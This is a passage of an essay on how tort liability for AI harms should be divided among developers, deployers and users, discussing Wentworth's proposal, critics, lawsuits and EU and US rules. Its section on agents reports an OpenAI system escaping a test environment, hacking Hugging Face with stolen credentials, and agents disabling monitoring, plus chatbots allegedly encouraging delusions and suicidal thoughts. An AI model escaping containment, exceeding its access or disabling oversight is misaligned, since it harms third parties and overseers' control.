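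The commenter with the backpack example suggested listing reasonable precautions and holding the manufacturer liable only if it skipped a relevant one. Victims would then have a reason to protect themselves whenever the manufacturer had done its part. This is close to a negligence standard. Companies would follow the list whether or not it worked, which is the flaw Wentworth criticised in malpractice law. The commenter agreed that the list would be imperfect but thought it would probably waste less than making one side pay for everything. Courts could also keep the manufacturer liable but reduce the award when a victim had neglected a cheap precaution. That would fit the case of the employer with the fake reports but make little difference in the celebrity's.

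### Letting the maker recover from the wrongdoer

The commenter who raised the problem of malice also bet that no insurance company would cover damage that a driver caused on purpose. Wentworth did a quick search, found that this seemed true, and revised his proposal. The maker or seller would still pay for all damage, including intentional damage, but could then sue whoever caused it on purpose.

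Suppose a user with $50,000 deliberately does $5 million of damage. The company pays the victims $5 million and recovers at most $50,000 from the user, so it bears at least $4.95 million, or 99 percent. If only the user were liable, the victims would bear that loss. If the same user does $30,000 of damage, the company can recover all of it, apart from the cost of going to court. The revised rule therefore leaves the company with most of the cost only when the damage far exceeds what the user can pay.

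Wentworth's main example was guns. Someone who goes on a shooting spree will soon owe far more in damages than they can pay, and under the revised rule the manufacturer or seller would pay the rest. Wentworth thought that anyone selling such a dangerous product should know their customers and insure everybody else against the harm those customers might do.

The commenter answered that it was debatable who should pay when the culprit cannot, and saw no clear reason why it should be the manufacturer by default. Someone else pointed out that a chainsaw maker could recover its money from Bill Gates if he murdered people with a chainsaw, but not from an ordinary person. The maker would therefore have a reason to charge Gates less. Sellers would also want to identify every customer, because they could not recover anything from an anonymous one. This might prevent some crimes, but honest customers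 would lose some privacy.

Another suggestion would let the victim collect the full amount from both the user and the maker. A commenter objected that this would pay people for getting hurt, since someone with $1,000 of damage would receive $2,000.

### Users who cannot pay

Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, another LessWrong post, argues for company liability on different grounds. Erdil asks whether a school shooter, the shop that sold the gun or the company that made it should be liable. If only the shooter is liable, the threat of damages won't deter most school shooters, because they are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay. If the shop is liable, it can require customers to buy insurance against committing a crime with the gun. Insurers would charge risky buyers more or turn them away, so the shop's liability would still discourage individuals.

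The law could instead require gun owners to carry insurance, but a shooter can steal a gun and ignore that requirement. A gun shop with no liability would protect its guns only as well as a laptop shop protects its laptops. An AI company could likewise protect its model no more carefully than ordinary property if it had no reason to worry about what a thief might do with a stolen copy.

Erdil's reasoning supports making AI companies liable if the main danger is harm too large for users to pay for. If users mostly do small amounts of harm, Erdil would hold the users liable, not the companies. For deliberate misuse, roughly the same parties would ultimately pay under Wentworth's revised rule, but the two tests can give different results in other cases.

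Suppose a confusing button leads 10,000 users to cause $200 of damage each, and moving the button would cost the company $50,000. Every user can afford $200, so Erdil's test would make the users liable. Wentworth's third principle would make the company pay, because a $50,000 change would prevent $2 million of damage. Wentworth's answer looks better here unless users notice the problem and switch to a safer product.

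Erdil's test and the third principle disagree in the opposite direction about kitchen knives. Suppose a man with no money stabs someone. Erdil's test gives a reason to charge the knife company or the shop, since the attacker can't pay. The third principle doesn't, because any knife useful for cooking is dangerous in an attack. Charging the company would compensate the victim, but it would prevent few attacks unless shops could tell which customers were dangerous. A user's inability to pay is a better reason to charge a company when the company can also help reduce the harm.

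AI companies would also be unable to pay the full damages for the largest harms, as LawAI points out. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal for the leading AI companies to share the damages that a liable company could not pay. The proposal is modelled on the state associations that cover claims when an American insurer fails, and it would give each company a financial reason to care how safe its rivals were.

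### Could Boeing have paid for September 11?

One commenter asked whether Wentworth's rule meant that the attacks of September 11, 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing, which had made the hijacked planes. Another commenter thought Boeing could easily have paid. This commenter multiplied about 3,000 deaths by a typical life insurance payout of $150,000, got $504 million, and compared it with a company worth about $150 billion. The multiplication actually gives $450 million, but a more serious problem is that courts often award much more than $150,000 for a death. The commenters proposed several other figures:

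| Basis for the payment | Per death | Total for 3,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Typical life insurance payout | $150,000 | $450 million |
| Wrongful-death suits, low end | $250,000 | $750 million |
| Wrongful-death suits, high end | $3 million | $9 billion |
| Statistical value of a life | $12.5 million | $37.5 billion |
| Jury award over talcum powder, without punitive damages | $25 million | $75 billion |

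A critic noted that $37.5 billion was comparable to Boeing's market value in 2001. The critic also cited a claim of $16 billion in property damage to businesses, which would bring the total to $53.5 billion before counting about 6,000 injuries. Someone else cited an estimate of around $35 billion in damage for New York City alone. The commenter who had started with life insurance accepted $35 billion as reasonable, but thought it strange to charge Boeing for the stock market's reaction or for what the government did afterwards.

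Wentworth argued that liability for September 11 could not put all aircraft makers out of business, because aircraft are worth so much more than the damage from the attacks. Prices would already have risen to cover such risks, and nearly every company would carry insurance. A rough calculation supports this for the industry as a whole. If there were one $53.5 billion attack every 30 years, and manufacturers sold 500 airliners a year, the cost would be about $3.6 million per plane, while large airliners cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

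However, the company that made the planes would owe the whole amount at once. If Weil is right that the largest insurance policies pay about $10 billion, insurance would cover less than a fifth of it. The commenter who distinguished error from malice warned that malicious users can do almost unlimited damage, so one attack could bankrupt a company whose products do more good than harm in the long run.

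Another critic expected real courts to ignore such calculations. The critic thought a company held liable for September 11 would face larger and larger claims until it no longer existed, even if a fair bill were $100 billion. The critic also worried that under Wentworth's rule, a carmaker with slightly better lawyers could beat a rival with slightly better cars. Wentworth asked whether fixed payments for each type of injury, as in workers' compensation, would solve these problems. Fixed payments would limit what juries could award, but a company could still owe thousands of them at once.

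The commenters spent much less time on whether Boeing could have prevented the attacks cheaply. Stronger cockpit doors might have kept the hijackers out, and American regulators required them afterwards. But airlines could also have fitted them, and better airport screening might have stopped the hijackers from boarding. Under the third principle, the case for making Boeing pay depends on how the costs of these precautions compare, and nobody in the thread estimated them.

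## Developers, deployers and users in AI cases

Many AI developers sell models that other companies build into their own products, whereas Boeing sells finished aircraft. A developer trains the model, a deployer may build it into a service such as a tutoring app, and a user gives the service instructions. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a model like Meta's Llama 2 is a component, not a product. The commenter wrote that making steel companies insure against the misuse of their steel would obviously be a bad idea, and that the same was true of models.

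Wentworth replied that companies deal with this all the time. When one firm places a big order for steel with another, their lawyers work out who will be responsible for which problems, and the firm that takes on most of them gets a better price.

This works when both firms can pay. Suppose a deployer's chatbot has a 3 percent chance each year of doing $10 million of damage to strangers, and the developer could cut that to 1 percent with a filter costing $50,000 a year. If the deployer is liable, the filter saves it $200,000 a year on average, so it will pay the developer to add one. But a start-up with only $100,000 would go bankrupt long before it had paid $10 million. The filter would save it only $2,000 a year, so it would have no reason to ask for one. The victims would recover 1 percent of their losses, and the developer would pay nothing. If victims could also collect from the developer,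 it would add the filter or make its customers buy insurance.

American law already allows claims against component makers. Sharkey quotes the California Supreme Court's reasoning that a component maker "may be in the best position to ensure product safety", and concludes that a developer can be liable for a defective model even if the developer disclaims responsibility for what others build with it.

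Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold turbines and other equipment without asbestos, somebody else added asbestos parts, and people who worked near the equipment fell ill. The US Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could have a duty to warn of the danger. Sharkey suggests that, by analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that users are training its model further on sexual images of children.

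*DeVries* supports Sharkey's argument less strongly than this suggests. The Court refused to base the duty on foreseeability alone. A manufacturer must warn only if its product requires the dangerous part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think users will realise the danger. An image generator doesn't require illegal images, and the people who add them know what they are doing. The decision also concerned only maritime law. The California court's reasoning about who can best ensure safety is a better basis for Sharkey's argument.

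### Open-weight models

A developer gives up most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that the developer often can't monitor how people use such a model, and that anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. Before publishing, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to release the weights. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model is usually better placed to prevent misuse.

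Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that product liability generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution. It would therefore not cover stolen models, models that a company uses only internally, or many open-source releases. Negligence could cover all three.

Wentworth's rule works poorly for open models whether it covers them or exempts them. Full liability would come close to a ban, as it would for other free software. But if only open models are exempt, people who want to do harm will switch to them. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the extra risk, but that this could change as models improved.

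### The three lawsuits Wentworth proposed

**Hallucinations.** In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters could not have prevented this. Riehl could check the answer, and he did so and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and cited terms of use that make users responsible for its output. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported that the judge let the case proceed in January 2024 without a detailed explanation. In May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI.

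OpenAI paid no damages. It would have owed none under Wentworth's rule either, because Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss. The rule would have affected another part of the decision, the judge's finding that Walters had not shown OpenAI was careless.

Some later plaintiffs do claim losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that it lost customers after Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. Google looks like the cheapest cost avoider here. If 10,000 people each spent five minutes checking a false summary, that would take more than 800 hours in total, whereas Google could correct the summary once. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year over false statements that he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot. Meta settled, so that case produced no ruling on who should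 pay.

**Deepfakes.** Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued Elon Musk's company xAI in January 2026. She alleges that its chatbot, Grok, made sexual images of her at the request of users on X, xAI's social network. Ramakrishnan lists her complaint among the first major batch of tort suits about general-purpose models.

If her allegations are true, this is a much better case for holding the company liable than a driver's licence forged in Photoshop. The same group of companies trained the model, ran it and published the images, so there was no separate deployer to blame. Many of the users were also anonymous. Prevention seems to have been fairly easy, since X announced within weeks of the public outcry that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The case would be harder if someone had made the images at home with an open-weight model.

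**Faked or unchecked reports.** In the best-known incident, Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for an Australian government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a generative AI model for some of the work. It was clearly the cheapest cost avoider, since checking 150 references at ten minutes each would take 25 hours, and accuracy was part of what the government was paying for. The government had a contract with Deloitte and got some money back without suing or having to argue about who built the model.

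*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* involves no such contract. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in 2024 but came to believe that her lawyer had misled her. She gave the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT, which encouraged her distrust. She then fired the lawyer and filed dozens of motions that courts found served no legitimate purpose. In March 2026 the insurer sued OpenAI for $10.3 million.

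This is close to what Wentworth had in mind, because the company is trying to recover money from the developer for something a user did. The *Designed to Cross* post blames the chatbot's design. But courts can reject worthless motions and penalise repeat filers, which may be cheaper than teaching a chatbot to recognise when somebody should drop a lawsuit. Charging OpenAI for every bad filing could also make it stop helping people who can't afford a lawyer.

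### Harm to users, and by them

None of Wentworth's three lawsuits involves an injured chatbot user, though such cases became the largest group. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. As Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains, the judge rejected the company's blanket argument that software cannot be a product. She allowed the design-defect claim to proceed, along with a claim that Google was liable as a component maker.

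At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would be enough to win. No jury tested Garcia's claims before Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product.

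Many more claims are pending. According to the National Law Review, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion involve a death, and that two of those who died were 16 and 17.

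Wentworth's first principle applies well here, since some users of any popular chatbot will be children or people in a mental health crisis, and the company can change how the chatbot responds to all of them. But some of these users would have harmed themselves anyway, which raises the same baseline problem that Wentworth faced with hospitals.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Florida's claims included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Texas on 23 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages, so the complaints do not represent eight independent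 investigations. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for children.

These eight suits rely on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want damages, penalties and court orders to change ChatGPT, and some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such a restriction would be a conditional ban, which Wentworth hoped liability would make unnecessary.

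Other plaintiffs blame OpenAI for what a user did to somebody else. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning. Under Wentworth's principles that defence would be irrelevant, though she would still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. Under current law, what OpenAI knew matters a great deal. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside the state cases, partly because the risks a company knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

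### Agents that nobody misused

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. No customer had misused the system. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI responds that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

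If the allegations are right, OpenAI is the clearest candidate for cheapest cost avoider, because it chose the test, built the environment and decided which safeguards to remove. Hugging Face could have improved its own security, but it had no way of knowing about the test. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues, much as Wentworth does, that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

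Yet Wentworth's rule covers widely available products, so it would not apply to an internal test. California is relying on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. It has asked for a penalty of $2,500 per violation, restitution and a court order. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. It could be far larger if the court counted everyone OpenAI allegedly misled. Neither count measures the harm, so the penalty would not work as a price in Wentworth's sense.

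A California law from 2025, AB 316, prevents defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but the plaintiff must still identify a law that the company broke.

### How new rules would divide liability

The European Union has moved closer to Wentworth's position than the United States has. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to avoid paying the victim. This largely protects victims when a deployer is bankrupt, because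 they can claim against the developer of a defective component instead.

But the directive would do little to help Wentworth's three plaintiffs. It covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, so a celebrity could claim for a deepfake only if the deepfake caused something like a medically recognised psychological illness. Companies can't claim, which rules out the employer with the faked reports. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

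The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), a 2025 US Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers in federal court on product liability principles. A deployer that substantially modified or deliberately misused the system would take on the developer's liability. The bill would settle whether AI is a product, but it would not make developers pay for all misuse. The American Law Institute has been working on its own principles of civil liability for AI since 2024.

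### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would keep negligence as the main basis for AI liability. His case against stricter rules rests largely on benefits that the developer can't charge for. For example, a volunteer might use a model that finds security flaws to fix a program that millions of people rely on, while a criminal uses the same model to break into a bank. Under Wentworth's rule, the developer pays for the bank's losses. Wentworth's usual answer is that prices would rise, but the developer can't charge the millions of people who are now safer, because they never bought the model. A jury in a negligence case can consider those benefits when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

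Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps. If a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may recover nothing, because the law usually imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. He proposes that courts recognise such a duty when an AI system does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He would also let a plaintiff reach a jury by showing that the system had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. That would bring negligence closer to Wentworth's rule in cases of malfunction, but not in cases of misuse.

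He also warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, since whatever they find may help the next plaintiff. This is a serious problem when developers understand the systems better than anyone else. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues nearly the opposite. When a technology is new and regulators don't know enough to write good rules, as with fracking, lawsuits reveal its dangers and give companies a reason to look for ways to reduce them.

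California's suit supports both of them. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and a lawsuit may be the only way to get the rest. But according to Boone, the complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other labs will have noticed that OpenAI's disclosures are being used against it. Liability without fault would remove one reason for secrecy, because courts would no longer ask what the company knew, but internal research could still help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules can fix this, and wants government or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

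### Protecting certified developers

Ball, a policy researcher, would reverse Wentworth's rule. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that met a higher standard of care. Developers that chose to join would get protection from tort claims over misuse by their customers, the claims that Wentworth wanted them to pay. The standards might cover monitoring for illicit requests, resistance to tricks that get around a model's restrictions, and testing for national security risks. The certifiers would compete with one another, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency.

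Under certification, unlike liability, somebody checks the developer before anything goes wrong. This matters most for disasters too large for any company to pay for. But certification can leave victims with nothing when the user can't pay. A certified developer would also have less reason to adopt a cheap safeguard that the standard didn't require, much like the doctors in Wentworth's malpractice example.

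In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests another way to replace lawsuits. AI systems would negotiate a contract for each business customer, with better terms for a florist than for a hospital, and AI companies would again be protected from tort claims. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for outsiders. But a reader replied that the main dispute is between a careless developer and an injured stranger who has no contract with it. The stranger takes no part in the negotiation, so lawmakers would have to set the minimum compensation.

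Ball's certification plan would not have stopped most of the recent suits by state governments, because it does not change consumer protection law. It also would not protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, where no customer misused anything. The plan would matter most in cases like the Florida State University shooting, where it would protect OpenAI if the company had met the certifier's standard. Under Wentworth's rule, OpenAI would instead have to pay for whatever harm its chatbot helped to cause and then try to recover the money from the gunman.
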